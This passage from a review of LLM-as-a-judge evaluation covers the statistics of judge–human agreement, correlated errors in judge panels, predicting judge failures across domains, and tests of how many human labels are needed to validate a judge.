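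Mukherjee and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that researchers could check before running any judge. They measured the dimensionality of human disagreement, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in people's ratings:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along one independent pattern. With three raters, $d$ is 1 if their scores always rise and fall together and 3 if their scores are unrelated and equally spread out.

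The researchers calculated $d$ for three criteria in each of three domains, giving nine values. It was about 2.1 for task quality and between 2.3 and 2.5 for linguistic acceptability and hallucinations. Across all nine values, $d$ had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the angle between judges and people, so judges tended to do worse where human disagreement had more dimensions. Among the six values for the two subjective criteria, the correlation was −0.03. $d$ therefore separated the checkable criterion from the subjective ones but didn't predict which subjective ratings a judge would match best.

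It also adds almost nothing to ordinary human-human agreement. If three raters have equally spread scores and every pair has a correlation of $r$, then

$$d = \frac{3}{1 + 2r^2}$$

For hallucinations in the finance domain, $r$ is 0.299, so the formula gives 2.54, and the measured value was 2.52. The formula's result is within 0.05 of the measured value in all nine cells. Human agreement predicted the angle slightly better than $d$ did, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Either measure can be used without running the judges, but both require several people to rate the same answers.

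### How many votes is a panel worth?

Researchers often combine judges from different developers in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. 100 people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of them.

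The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey research converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. Adding more similar judges can't raise the result above $1/0.391 \approx 2.6$.

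The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. In a simulation with the same error rates but independent errors, the majority was right about 94% of the time. On three other sets of items, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, though identifying the best judge requires human labels.

Using judges from different developers didn't help much. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each included models from two developers, and Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of all. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

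The human labels may make the problem look worse than it is. Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous pairs, and where people are nearly split, judges that all choose the less popular answer count as making the same mistake even if that answer is defensible. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the problem, because the nine judges were still worth only about 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

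### Discounting judges that copy one another

If some judges' votes are redundant, one could give them less weight. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time, "yes" and "no" are equally common, and all three say "yes". If their errors are independent, "yes" has a 93% chance of being right. If two of the judges always give the same answer, the panel has only two independent votes, and the chance is 84%.

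Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, developed a method at Amazon that makes this adjustment without human labels. It estimates the odds of "yes" from the votes and from the relationships between them:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = b_0 + \sum_j a_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk} J_j J_k$$

$J_j$ is 1 if judge $j$ says "yes" and 0 otherwise, $a_j$ is that judge's weight, and $b_{jk}$ adjusts the total when judges $j$ and $k$ both say "yes". The constant $b_0$ reflects how common "yes" is. The method first guesses each item's true label. It then uses the guesses to estimate how reliable and interdependent the judges are, uses those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats these two steps.

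The researchers also prove that if a vote ignores the dependence between judges, it can keep making errors no matter how many judges are added, even if each one is better than chance. This happens when nearly all the judges sometimes lean toward the wrong answer together.

Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* reports the method's accuracy with ten judges.

| Task | Simple majority | Votes weighted by estimated accuracy | Correlated judges discounted |
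|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 0.804 | 0.820 | 0.912 |
| Is a comment toxic? | 0.695 | 0.694 | 0.792 |
| Is a summary factually correct? | 0.561 | 0.737 | 0.806 |

Balasubramanian and colleagues report similar results with six judges for passages (0.90) and toxic comments (0.79), but only 0.68 for summaries. These are large gains for a method that uses only the judges' votes. In Kohli's tests, by contrast, the stable methods for combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Kohli did not test the Amazon method, and the tasks differed, so it isn't clear how far its gains would carry over.

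The method looks for a hidden yes-or-no label that would explain the votes, but the votes can't show whether that label is the quality people care about. If every judge scores politeness as warmth, the hidden label may be politeness. *CARE*, an aggregation method unrelated to the counselling study of the same name, models influences shared by all the judges, such as a text's length or formality. But telling quality from a shared bias still requires some further assumption or human label. Two of Amazon's three tests had factual answers, and the errors in the summaries were planted. Only the toxicity labels came from people's opinions, and no test covered a quality such as warmth or comfort.

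A few human labels can therefore make a panel more useful. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that using these labels to calibrate the whole panel is usually better than using them to drop the least accurate judges.

### A judge that agrees with itself

Agreement between repeated runs of one judge is even weaker evidence that people will agree. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama gave exactly the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so on 92.3%. Yet their correlations with the average of nine people's ratings were only 0.275 for Llama, the more consistent judge, and 0.340 for Qwen. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average.

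The two judges' correlation with each other was 0.531, higher than either one's correlation with people. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, because pairs of people had an average correlation of 0.967, which is extraordinarily high for ratings of open-ended answers. The answers came from a version of GPT-2, a tiny 2019 model, and many were very short, so we can't infer much from these results about how strong judges rate good answers. But the results do show that judges can be consistent without being accurate, as was the case for the judge of customer-service conversations.

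Some tests of consistency are more demanding. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, assess judges with principles from rational choice theory, partly because human labels have biases of their own. Under one well-known principle, transitivity, a judge that prefers answer A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. A judge that breaks this rule can't give a coherent ranking. But a judge that always prefers the shorter answer satisfies it, so passing shows only that the judge has a stable standard.

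### What consensus and disagreement can show

Disagreement between LLM judges is stronger evidence about how well they match people than agreement is. If two judges give different yes-or-no answers on 40% of texts, one of them must contradict the human label on each of those texts, so their average agreement with people can't exceed 80%. If they give the same answer on every text, their agreement with people could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

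This helps reconcile the two studies. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, the judges agreed most with one another on task quality, where they also agreed most with people. If we apply Ahmed and colleagues' cut-off of 0.5 to these correlations, task quality passes with 0.530 and the two subjective criteria fail. The comparison with people is misleading. On linguistic acceptability, the judges matched human-human agreement, but both figures were low and the two groups were partly responding to different things. Judges can also pass the cut-off and still agree much less with people. On the conciseness of code summaries, models had an alpha of 0.74 with one another but only 0.21 with people. In the study of simulated companions, two judges' rankings correlated at 0.94 with each other and 0.545 with people's.

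Disagreement between judges can also mislead. One good judge may disagree with several poor ones, which would outvote it if the majority decided. Judges may rank texts in the same order but differ in severity, as they did on the Brazilian essays, so measures that require matching scores will overstate their disagreement. Where models disagree because a text is ambiguous, people are likely to disagree too.

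A reasonable use of consensus is to find problems before asking experts to rate anything. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* uses it to screen judges of a dental hygiene coach's answers. It keeps a local judge for further testing if, on at least four of seven criteria, the judge agrees with two commercial judges about as well as they agree with each other. Two of the three local judges showed no clear difference from that level of agreement on six criteria. The comparison also exposed a commercial judge that reported hallucinations no other judge found. But failing to detect a difference doesn't show that two judges are equivalent, and a small test would let more judges through. The researchers also warn that the judges could share a bias, and no dental expert has yet rated the coach's answers.

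Consensus can also help researchers choose which texts people should check. In Kohli's main test, the panel was right on 90.9% of the 319 pairs where all nine judges agreed, compared with 63.1% of the other 681. Checking those 681 first would therefore find most of the errors, but it would miss 29 on which the judges were unanimous. Independent judges would be expected to make less than one such error. People should therefore also check some texts on which every judge agrees.

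## How well can a judge's failures be predicted from features of the domain?

Disagreement within a panel shows which texts people should check, but only after somebody has chosen the domain and run the judges. Predicting failures from features known in advance would be more useful. A company could use predictions about single items to decide which emotional-support replies a person should read, and a prediction about the whole domain to decide whether to use a judge for emotional support at all.

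Researchers have had modest success predicting which individual items a judge will get wrong. They have hardly tested whether they can predict how well a judge will do across a whole domain. Success with items doesn't show that they can, because a method can find the worst tenth of a judge's verdicts without showing whether the rest are any good.

### Texts that are hard for people and texts that are hard for judges

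In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong and colleagues asked whether people and LLM judges have trouble with the same texts. They used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles. Eight people (three experts and five crowd workers) had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Seventeen small downloadable models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rated the same summaries.

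The researchers fitted the many-facet Rasch model separately to the people and the judges to get an expected score for each rating. Residual hardness is the average distance between the actual scores $y_r$ and the expected scores $\hat{y}_r$ for one summary on one criterion, over all raters $r$ in the group $R$:

$$H = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} |y_r - \hat{y}_r|$$

Suppose the model predicts that three raters will give a summary 4.2, 3.8 and 3.5 for coherence, and they give it 5, 2 and 4. The distances are 0.8, 1.8 and 0.5, so the hardness is their average, 1.03. A terrible summary can have a hardness near zero if every rater scores it about as low as the model predicted.

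Human and LLM estimates of summary quality had a correlation of 0.37, but their estimates of hardness had a correlation of only 0.15. With only the three experts and the seven largest judges included, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was only 0.09 for hardness. Each hardness score averages a small number of deviations, so noise probably hides part of the relationship. Even so, better judges agreed much more with experts about which summaries were good, but not noticeably more about which were hard to rate.

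The next table counts a summary as hard if its hardness is above the group's overall median.

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for judges | Easy for people but hard for judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 51% | 75% | 36% |
| Fluency | 49% | 49% | 23% |
| Relevance | 43% | 42% | 22% |
| Coherence | 57% | 35% | 12% |

Cong and colleagues suggest that factual consistency is hard for LLM judges because they have to check each claim against the article, while coherence is hard for people because their standards vary. Stronger models may not have the same difficulty with factual consistency, since GPT-4o nearly matched people in judging the faithfulness of summaries in JUDGE-BENCH.

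Low hardness also doesn't mean the judges are right. If all 17 judges overrated the coherence of the same summaries, those summaries could count as easy for them.

Cases that were easy for people but hard for judges made up 23% of the total, compared with the 25% expected if human hardness and judge hardness were unrelated. A predictor of these cases used the words in the article and the summary, their lengths, counts of digits and negations, and whether the system copied sentences or wrote new ones. It ranked one of these cases above one of the others 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on relevance, at 72%.

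The judge was more likely to fail at rating relevance when a summary heavily condensed its article, while digits and negations mattered more for predicting failures on factual consistency. These correlations don't establish what causes the failures. Removing the measure of condensing from a predictor based on surface features hardly changed its accuracy, probably because the lengths of the article and summary carry the same information.

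The predictor also did worse on new articles. Its average precision, a measure of how many flagged cases are real, fell from 0.34 to 0.29 when the researchers held out all the summaries of an article together. Guessing gives 0.23, so the predictor lost about half of its advantage over guessing, even though the new articles came from the same dataset. The researchers did not test it on other datasets.

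### Choosing judges for each item

*Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) uses similar predictions to choose which judges to trust. Its system, Jury-on-Demand, draws on a pool of ten judges. For each judge and criterion, it learns from human ratings to predict when the judge's score is likely to be close to the human one, using features such as length, readability and topic. It then picks the most reliable judges for each new text and averages their scores, weighted by predicted reliability. If three judges have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and give scores of 4, 3 and 5, the result is (3.6 + 1.8 + 2.5)/2.0 = 3.95.

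On one task, judging whether answers were supported by retrieved documents, Jury-on-Demand's scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) of 0.68 with human ratings. The correlation was 0.65 for an average with fixed weights, 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a simple average of all ten judges.

Those results come from new texts in familiar datasets. The study also held out whole datasets, which seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing item-level prediction on new domains.

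| Criterion | Dataset held out | Jury-on-Demand | Fixed jury | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of answers | ALCE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Relevance of answers | HotpotQA | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Relevance of answers | MS MARCO | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Support for summaries | DialSummEval | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Support for summaries | SummEval | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Support for summaries | TL;DR | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
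| Support for summaries | UniSumEval | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Jury-on-Demand beat the fixed jury on six of the seven datasets. This is encouraging, but the pool includes three much weaker judges, so some of the gain may come from learning to leave them out. The new datasets also shared the task and criterion of the training data, so the results don't show whether a system trained on summaries, for example, would work on emotional support.

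The test also doesn't show whether the system could have warned a company about a bad domain. The system's correlation with human judgments was 0.92 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on MS MARCO. Knowing which judges to prefer is useful on both datasets, but someone deciding where to use judges needs to predict that difference.

Some of the learned patterns may not transfer, because they depend on how a dataset was built. For example, all the judges did worse on longer answers. Most short answers were either fully supported or severely unsupported, and these are easy to tell apart, while many long ones were partly supported. In a domain where long answers are usually fully supported, length might not predict the judges' failures.

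### Risk scores without human labels

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the risk that a panel's majority verdict is wrong without using human labels. Their score, SCUR, combines three warning signs:

- **Uncertainty ($z_U$):** the panel has no clear overall preference.
- **Mismatch ($z_C$):** individual judges are unsure, or their confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' answers would predict.
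- **Sensitivity ($z_S$):** preferences shift when the researchers swap the answers or change the rubric.

Each sign becomes a percentile, so 0.90 means that the item looks at least as worrying as 90% of a reference set from the same benchmark. The score is

$$\text{SCUR} = 1 - \sqrt[3]{(1 - z_U)(1 - z_C)(1 - z_S)}$$

In one comparison, four of five judges chose the same wrong answer. The percentiles were 0.983, 0.967 and 0.833, which gives a risk of 0.955, whereas counting votes would have made the verdict look fairly safe.

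Across five benchmarks, SCUR rated a wrong verdict as riskier than a right one 70% of the time on average, compared with 67% for the best simpler measure. The half of verdicts that SCUR rated safest had an average error rate of 14.7%, compared with 17.4% for the half that the simpler measure rated safest.

Ba and colleagues fitted and tested the score within each benchmark, so they didn't test transfer either. One could refit the score in a new domain without labels, but its percentiles only compare items within that domain, so a low risk score is no reason to trust a judge in an untested domain. Even if every verdict there were poor, half would still rank as the safer half. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, the safer half had an error rate of 24%, higher than the 19% for all verdicts on HaluEval, a test of hallucination detection.

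### The evidence across domains

No published regression or meta-analysis appears to have tested whether features such as intimacy, cultural variation and checkability predict how well an LLM judge agrees with people across many domains. The closest studies cover only one kind of material or measure something other than agreement with people.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's short answers. Models agreed with people less on reading questions than on science questions. How much people agreed with each other on a question had no detectable effect on how much models agreed with them, and models did worst on some of the questions that people scored most consistently. Hardy concludes that human agreement is useful for checking label quality, but not for predicting how models will behave.

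That conclusion is too strong for the data. All 890 results concern the same ten questions, so there are only ten values of human agreement. In the most cautious version of the analysis, the estimated effect is 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.28, so there could be an effect in either direction. Many of the results also come from models trained for scoring, not prompted judges. Published results may be selective too, since Hardy found that most other papers using this dataset left out some of the questions or the standard statistic.

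*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used labels from 18 models to test hypotheses across 37 social science annotation tasks, and recorded how often the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. The rate ranged from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for classifying ideology with some models. Agreement among human annotators did not predict the rate, but the study had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, leaving an average alpha of 0.91, so agreement could not vary much between tasks. A wrong conclusion also does not mean that a model's labels agreed poorly with human labels, since a few errors in the wrong places can reverse a finding.

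In a regression covering 37 tasks, the identity of the task accounted for 21% of the explained variance, compared with less than 1% for the style of prompt. This shows that tasks differ, but it doesn't help predict how a judge will do on a new task, because the regression estimates a separate baseline for each of the 37 and has none for any other task.

Goodall and colleagues found the same limit in their study of rituals. The models, texts and features they measured explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy. Giving each ritual its own baseline raised this to 72%, so rituals differed in ways that the measured features did not capture.

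### The sample size is the number of domains

A study with a million ratings from ten domains has only ten data points for relating a judge's failures to features of the domain. More ratings from the same ten domains make each data point more precise but don't increase the number of data points.

In Kumar and colleagues' study of empathy, for example, the correlation of 0.67 between the experts' agreement with one another and Gemini's agreement with them rests on 21 questions. The usual way to get an interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ points is to transform it, add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and transform back:

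$$z = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1 + r}{1 - r} \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n - 3}}$$

Here $z$ is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.24, which gives a 95% interval of 0.35 to 1.27. The corresponding interval for the correlation is 0.34 to 0.85, so human agreement could plausibly explain anywhere from 12% to 72% of the variation between questions.

The table applies this to other studies. The correlations for hate speech and the six benchmarks are calculated from agreement figures reported by Sachdeva and Boudol and by Li and colleagues.

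| Material | Points | Correlation between human agreement and the judges' results | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic conversations | 21 questions | 0.67 | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| Hate speech | 10 questions | 0.73 | 0.18 to 0.93 |
| Descriptions of rituals | 6 features | 0.61 | −0.40 to 0.95 |
| Six mixed benchmarks | 6 benchmarks | 0.88 | 0.26 to 0.99 |

All four correlations are positive, which is better evidence than any one of them alone. But they're compatible with anything from a modest relationship to a very strong one, and three of the four compare criteria within a single domain or study.

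Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the points as independent. The 21 empathy questions come from only four datasets, and questions from the same dataset share conversations and raters. A feature such as intimacy would also be much the same for every question in a dataset, so the effective sample size for it is closer to four than to 21. With four points, a correlation of 0.67 has an interval of roughly −0.82 to 0.99.

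Testing several features at once makes small samples more misleading. A regression with $p$ useless features and $n$ domains will still explain, on average, $p/(n-1)$ of the variance by chance. With five features and 21 domains, that is 25%.

### Features that travel together

It is often hard to check whether a reply in an intimate exchange is good, and what counts as a good reply to a grieving friend also varies between cultures and individuals. Mathematical answers are impersonal, checkable and much the same everywhere. If a judge does well on maths and badly on grief, any of these three differences could be the reason.

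Li and colleagues' study of grading scales shows this with real data. Twelve graduate students and six LLM judges rated 25 items from each of six benchmarks, using scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The last three columns give intraclass correlations between the judges' average ratings and the students'.

| Benchmark | Type | Reliability of the students' average (0 to 5) | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
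|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B, sentence similarity | Objective | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| ToxiGen, toxicity | Objective | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| MoralChoice, moral decisions | Mixed | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| SummEval, summaries | Subjective | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| MT-Bench, chatbot answers | Subjective | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| TruthfulQA, truthfulness | Mixed | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

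The judges did well on the three benchmarks where people agreed most. Those three include both objective benchmarks and neither subjective one, so we can't tell from these data whether agreement or objectivity matters.

More domains would help, but the number needed grows when features are correlated. If two features have a correlation of $c$ across domains, separating their effects takes about $1/(1 - c^2)$ times as many domains as it would if they were uncorrelated. That is 2.8 times as many for a correlation of 0.8 and 5.3 times as many for 0.9.

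*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of how well people and AI systems work together, tests each feature in a separate regression and treats the differences as descriptive, because the features overlap between experiments.

### Scale, prompt and model

Domains also differ in how researchers studied them. On the 0 to 5 scale in the table above, the judges agreed with people most on SummEval, less on TruthfulQA and least on MT-Bench. On the 0 to 10 scale, they agreed most on MT-Bench. A reviewer who compared a study of chatbot answers on one scale with a study of summaries on another could therefore rank the two domains wrongly.

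Each benchmark has 25 items, so some of these changes are probably noise. But the top three benchmarks are well ahead of the bottom three on every scale, so scale is unlikely to explain large differences between domains, though it can easily produce small ones.

The choice of judge matters at least as much. On the 0-to-5 scale, GPT-4o's agreement with people across all the benchmarks was 0.82, and Mistral 7B's was 0.60. Minor changes to a prompt can also change scores. In Jury-on-Demand, leaving the list of valid scores out of the prompt changed about 30% of scores by a point.

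Sometimes the scoring scale and the domain change together. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four judges on altered texts and found them more dependable on yes-or-no questions about safety than on student essays scored from 1 to 6. The researchers suspect that the number of score levels is responsible, but the difference in subject could also explain the result, because they tested neither subject on the other's scale.

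The statistic also contributed because it counted only exact matches. It treated an essay score that was one point off as a complete failure, even though the judges' essay scores correlated with the intended ones at 0.90 to 0.96. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a research synthesis, faces a similar obstacle even within one domain, because studies report different statistics, some of which measure association, not agreement.

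A domain may be harder for some judges than for others. In Dev and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's results varied most from test to test on the essays and least on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern. This is weak evidence because they used only ten texts from each benchmark, but it is a reason to include several judges in any comparison of domains.

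### A study that could answer the question

A sound study would choose domains where intimacy and checkability vary separately. It would include intimate exchanges with a checkable quality, such as whether a couple's budget adds up, and impersonal writing without one, such as a poem about the sea judged on whether it is moving. It would also need many domains, since even with 60 independent domains, a correlation of 0.67 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.79.

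Several people should code each domain's features from a description and a few sample texts before anyone runs a judge. Otherwise, a coder who knows that judges failed on a domain may be more likely to call it intimate or hard to verify. How well the coders agree also matters, because a feature that people can't code consistently won't be much use for prediction.

A study comparing domains should use the same scales, prompt format and set of judges in each. The outcome it predicts should be the judge's agreement with people relative to the human level, with both measured against the same reference. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an LLM judge correlates at 0.715 with the average of 16 experts, which is four and a half times the experts' average correlation with one another, 0.158. But one expert should correlate at about 0.34 with the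 average of the other 15, so the fair ratio is about two.

If the outcome is the judge's performance relative to human agreement, and human agreement is also a predictor, chance variation in agreement pushes the two in opposite directions. When the raters in one domain happen to agree unusually little on the sampled texts, the predictor is too low and the judge's relative performance looks too high. Measuring the predictor and the outcome on different texts, with different raters, avoids this.

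The researchers should then predict each domain from a model fitted to all the others, leaving out every text and criterion from that domain. Cong and colleagues' predictor lost about half of its advantage when it was applied to new articles, so a test on new texts from familiar domains would be too easy. The predictions should also be more accurate than guessing the average result for every domain and more accurate than using human agreement alone. If the five features together don't predict better than human agreement, there is little reason to code the other four.

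Finally, the researchers should settle on a prediction formula and test it, unchanged, on judges released later. This would also help explain why the features predict failure. If judges fail in some domains because they lack knowledge or reasoning ability, the link between the features and failure should weaken as models improve. If they fail because the transcript leaves out what the participants know, or because people want different things, better models should fail in much the same domains.

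## How many human labels does it take to decide?

Nobody can yet reliably predict from a domain's features how well a judge will do there, so using one in a new domain requires some human labels first. A few dozen may be too few. If the rule is to accept any judge that agrees with at least 80% of the labels, a judge whose true agreement rate is 75% will pass about 26% of the time on a random sample of 50 items, and about 6% of the time on a sample of 200. The 80% threshold is also arbitrary, because in some domains people don't agree with one another that often.

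### Leaving out one person at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace the fixed cut-off with a comparison between the judge and individual people. They recommend having at least three people label the same items. The test then works as follows:

1. Leave out one person. On each item, measure how well that person's label matches the other people's labels, and how well the judge's label matches them.
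2. Calculate the share of items on which the person does at least as well as the judge, and the share on which the judge does at least as well as the person. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract a margin from the person's share, because the judge is cheaper.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's share is higher than the person's reduced share by more than chance would explain. If so, the judge wins against that person.
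5. Repeat this for each person, and accept the judge if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three people and a judge label 100 replies as warm or not. When we leave out Ana, she matches the other two people better than the judge does on 9 replies, the judge does better on 7, and they tie on 84. Ana's share is therefore 0.93 and the judge's is 0.91. If we score each reply as 1 when Ana does better, −1 when the judge does and 0 for a tie, the standard deviation is 0.40. With a margin of 0.10,

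$$t = \frac{(0.93 - 0.91) - 0.10}{0.40/\sqrt{100}} = -2.0$$

If the judge were worse than Ana by the full margin, a result this low would occur only about 2.4% of the time. The judge therefore wins the comparison at the usual 5% level, even though Ana did slightly better.

The result depends heavily on the number of ties. If Ana did better on 22 replies and the judge on 20, the shares would be 0.80 and 0.78. The gap would be the same, but the standard deviation would rise to 0.65 and $t$ would be only −1.2, so the judge wouldn't win. With these shares, the judge would need about 180 replies to win.

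Comparing the judge with several people gives it several chances to win by luck, so Calderon and colleagues correct for this. With three people, a p-value of 0.024 counts as a win if the other two p-values are also below about 0.027. If the judge clearly fails against one person, it passes only if its p-values against the other two are both 0.018 or less.

### Which judges passed

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Two of the models couldn't process images, so each was tested on only eight. The table shows the results with an ordinary prompt.

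| Dataset | Task | Raters | Margin | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB-S | Star ratings of restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Sentiment in restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
| Framing | How articles frame climate change | Skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Lesion | Features of skin lesions | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| WAX | How two words are related | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
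| 10k Prompts | Quality of prompts | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Emotional support for queer youth | Experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
| KiloGram | Descriptions of abstract shapes | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |
| SummEval | Quality of summaries | Experts | 0.20 | None |
| MT-Bench | Preference between chatbot answers | Experts | 0.20 | None |

Two models passed on SummEval after the researchers put four rated examples in the prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench with any prompt, although the claim that judges match human agreement comes from this benchmark. That failure is weak evidence against the judges because the test used only 120 comparisons with about two labels each, so there was often just one other person to match. GPT-4o agreed with the majority label 68% of the time, and pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time.

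A model can pass overall and still fail on particular criteria. GPT-4o passed on emotional support, but every model failed on four of that dataset's ten criteria. Those criteria often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

A weak judge can also pass by usually giving the most common score. Mistral 7B, whose scores correlated at only 0.12 with people's across SummEval, passed on factual consistency. People had given 89% of those summaries a 5, and Mistral was the only model that gave 5s nearly as often. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

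### Who sets the margin?

The researchers who want to use the judge choose the margin. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.20 when the human raters are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.10 when they are crowd workers, with smaller margins if the raters often disagree with each other. They allow larger margins for experts because a judge saves more when it replaces someone expensive.

The choice of margin can determine whether a model passes. Of four models tested at different margins, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and all failed on every dataset but one when it was below 0.05. With a margin of 0.20 and enough data, the test would accept a judge that did worse than a person on 30 items in every 100 and better on only 11.

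The rule of thumb is questionable in domains such as medicine, where experts are expensive but mistakes can be serious. Calderon and colleagues list the seriousness of mistakes as a reason to adjust the margin. But a company that saves money by using the judge may not bear the consequences of its mistakes, so it has an incentive to choose a generous margin. The company should at least fix the margin before seeing the results, and explain how many extra errors it would tolerate and why.

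The choice of human raters matters too, because an LLM judge can more easily outperform careless ones. Calderon and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how well the raters agreed. They find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough with a margin of 0.20, and 100 to 150 with a margin of 0.10. With three raters, that comes to roughly 150 to 450 human labels.

### When different people label different items

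The alternative annotator test only works if each person labels enough items to be tested individually. Crowd workers often label only a few, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. Omar and colleagues report that 11 of their 20 datasets didn't meet the requirements of such tests. AltRA-Test avoids the problem by testing the whole pool of raters at once.

The test replaces one of the three human labels on each item with the judge's label and measures how much disagreement rises. It repeats this on 300 random samples of the items, drawn with repeats allowed, and accepts the judge if disagreement rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the samples. For example, if people have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so a 10% rise would lower alpha by 0.04, to 0.56.

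Because the margin grows with human disagreement, a pass means less where people agree less. Replacing one of three labels leaves one pair of people and creates two pairs of a person and the judge. If the judge uses each label about as often as people do, the new alpha is roughly

$$\alpha_{\text{mixed}} \approx \frac{\alpha_{\text{people}} + 2\alpha_{\text{judge}}}{3}$$

where $\alpha_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's agreement with one person. This gives the lowest agreement with which a judge could pass, given unlimited data.

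| People with one another | Lowest alpha after replacement | Judge's agreement with a person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Omar and colleagues set their minimum human alpha at 0.20, partly because random labels began to pass in their simulations once alpha fell below 0.1. But even at 0.20, a judge whose labels are barely better than random could pass, so a stricter margin would make sense in domains where human alpha is near that minimum.

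In simulations with known correct labels, when a judge was more accurate than people, the test accepted it 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. It accepted less accurate judges less than 5% of the time. Results were similar on a dataset of photographs with known labels, where the test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

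Across all the real datasets, 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings passed when the judges reasoned step by step. The number rose to 95 with each judge's best prompt, but that gave each judge up to five chances to pass. The dataset mattered more than the judge or the prompt. Every judge passed for restaurant reviews, but none did for a dataset called Loneliness, where the human labels had an alpha of 0.90 and replacing one label with a judge's lowered it to 0.61 at best.

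### Screening by the human range

Han and colleagues used a different rule in *Judge's Verdict*. For each of the 36 judges that reached a correlation of 0.80 with people, they compared the judge's average kappa with individual annotators to the annotators' kappas with one another:

$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \text{mean}(\kappa_{\text{people}})}{\text{SD}(\kappa_{\text{people}})}$$

Han and colleagues called a judge human-like if $z$ was between −1 and 1, and 23 judges qualified. They called another four, which scored above 1, "super-consistent". These four may be more reliable than people, or they may oversimplify difficult cases.

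The correlation screen is an easy way to remove poor judges, but the human range is less reliable. There were only three annotators, so its standard deviation comes from three kappas. If each pair happened to agree about equally well, the human range would be very narrow. The result also depends on the cut-off, since requiring $z$ to be above −0.5 would leave 18 judges, while allowing anything above −1.96 would leave 33.

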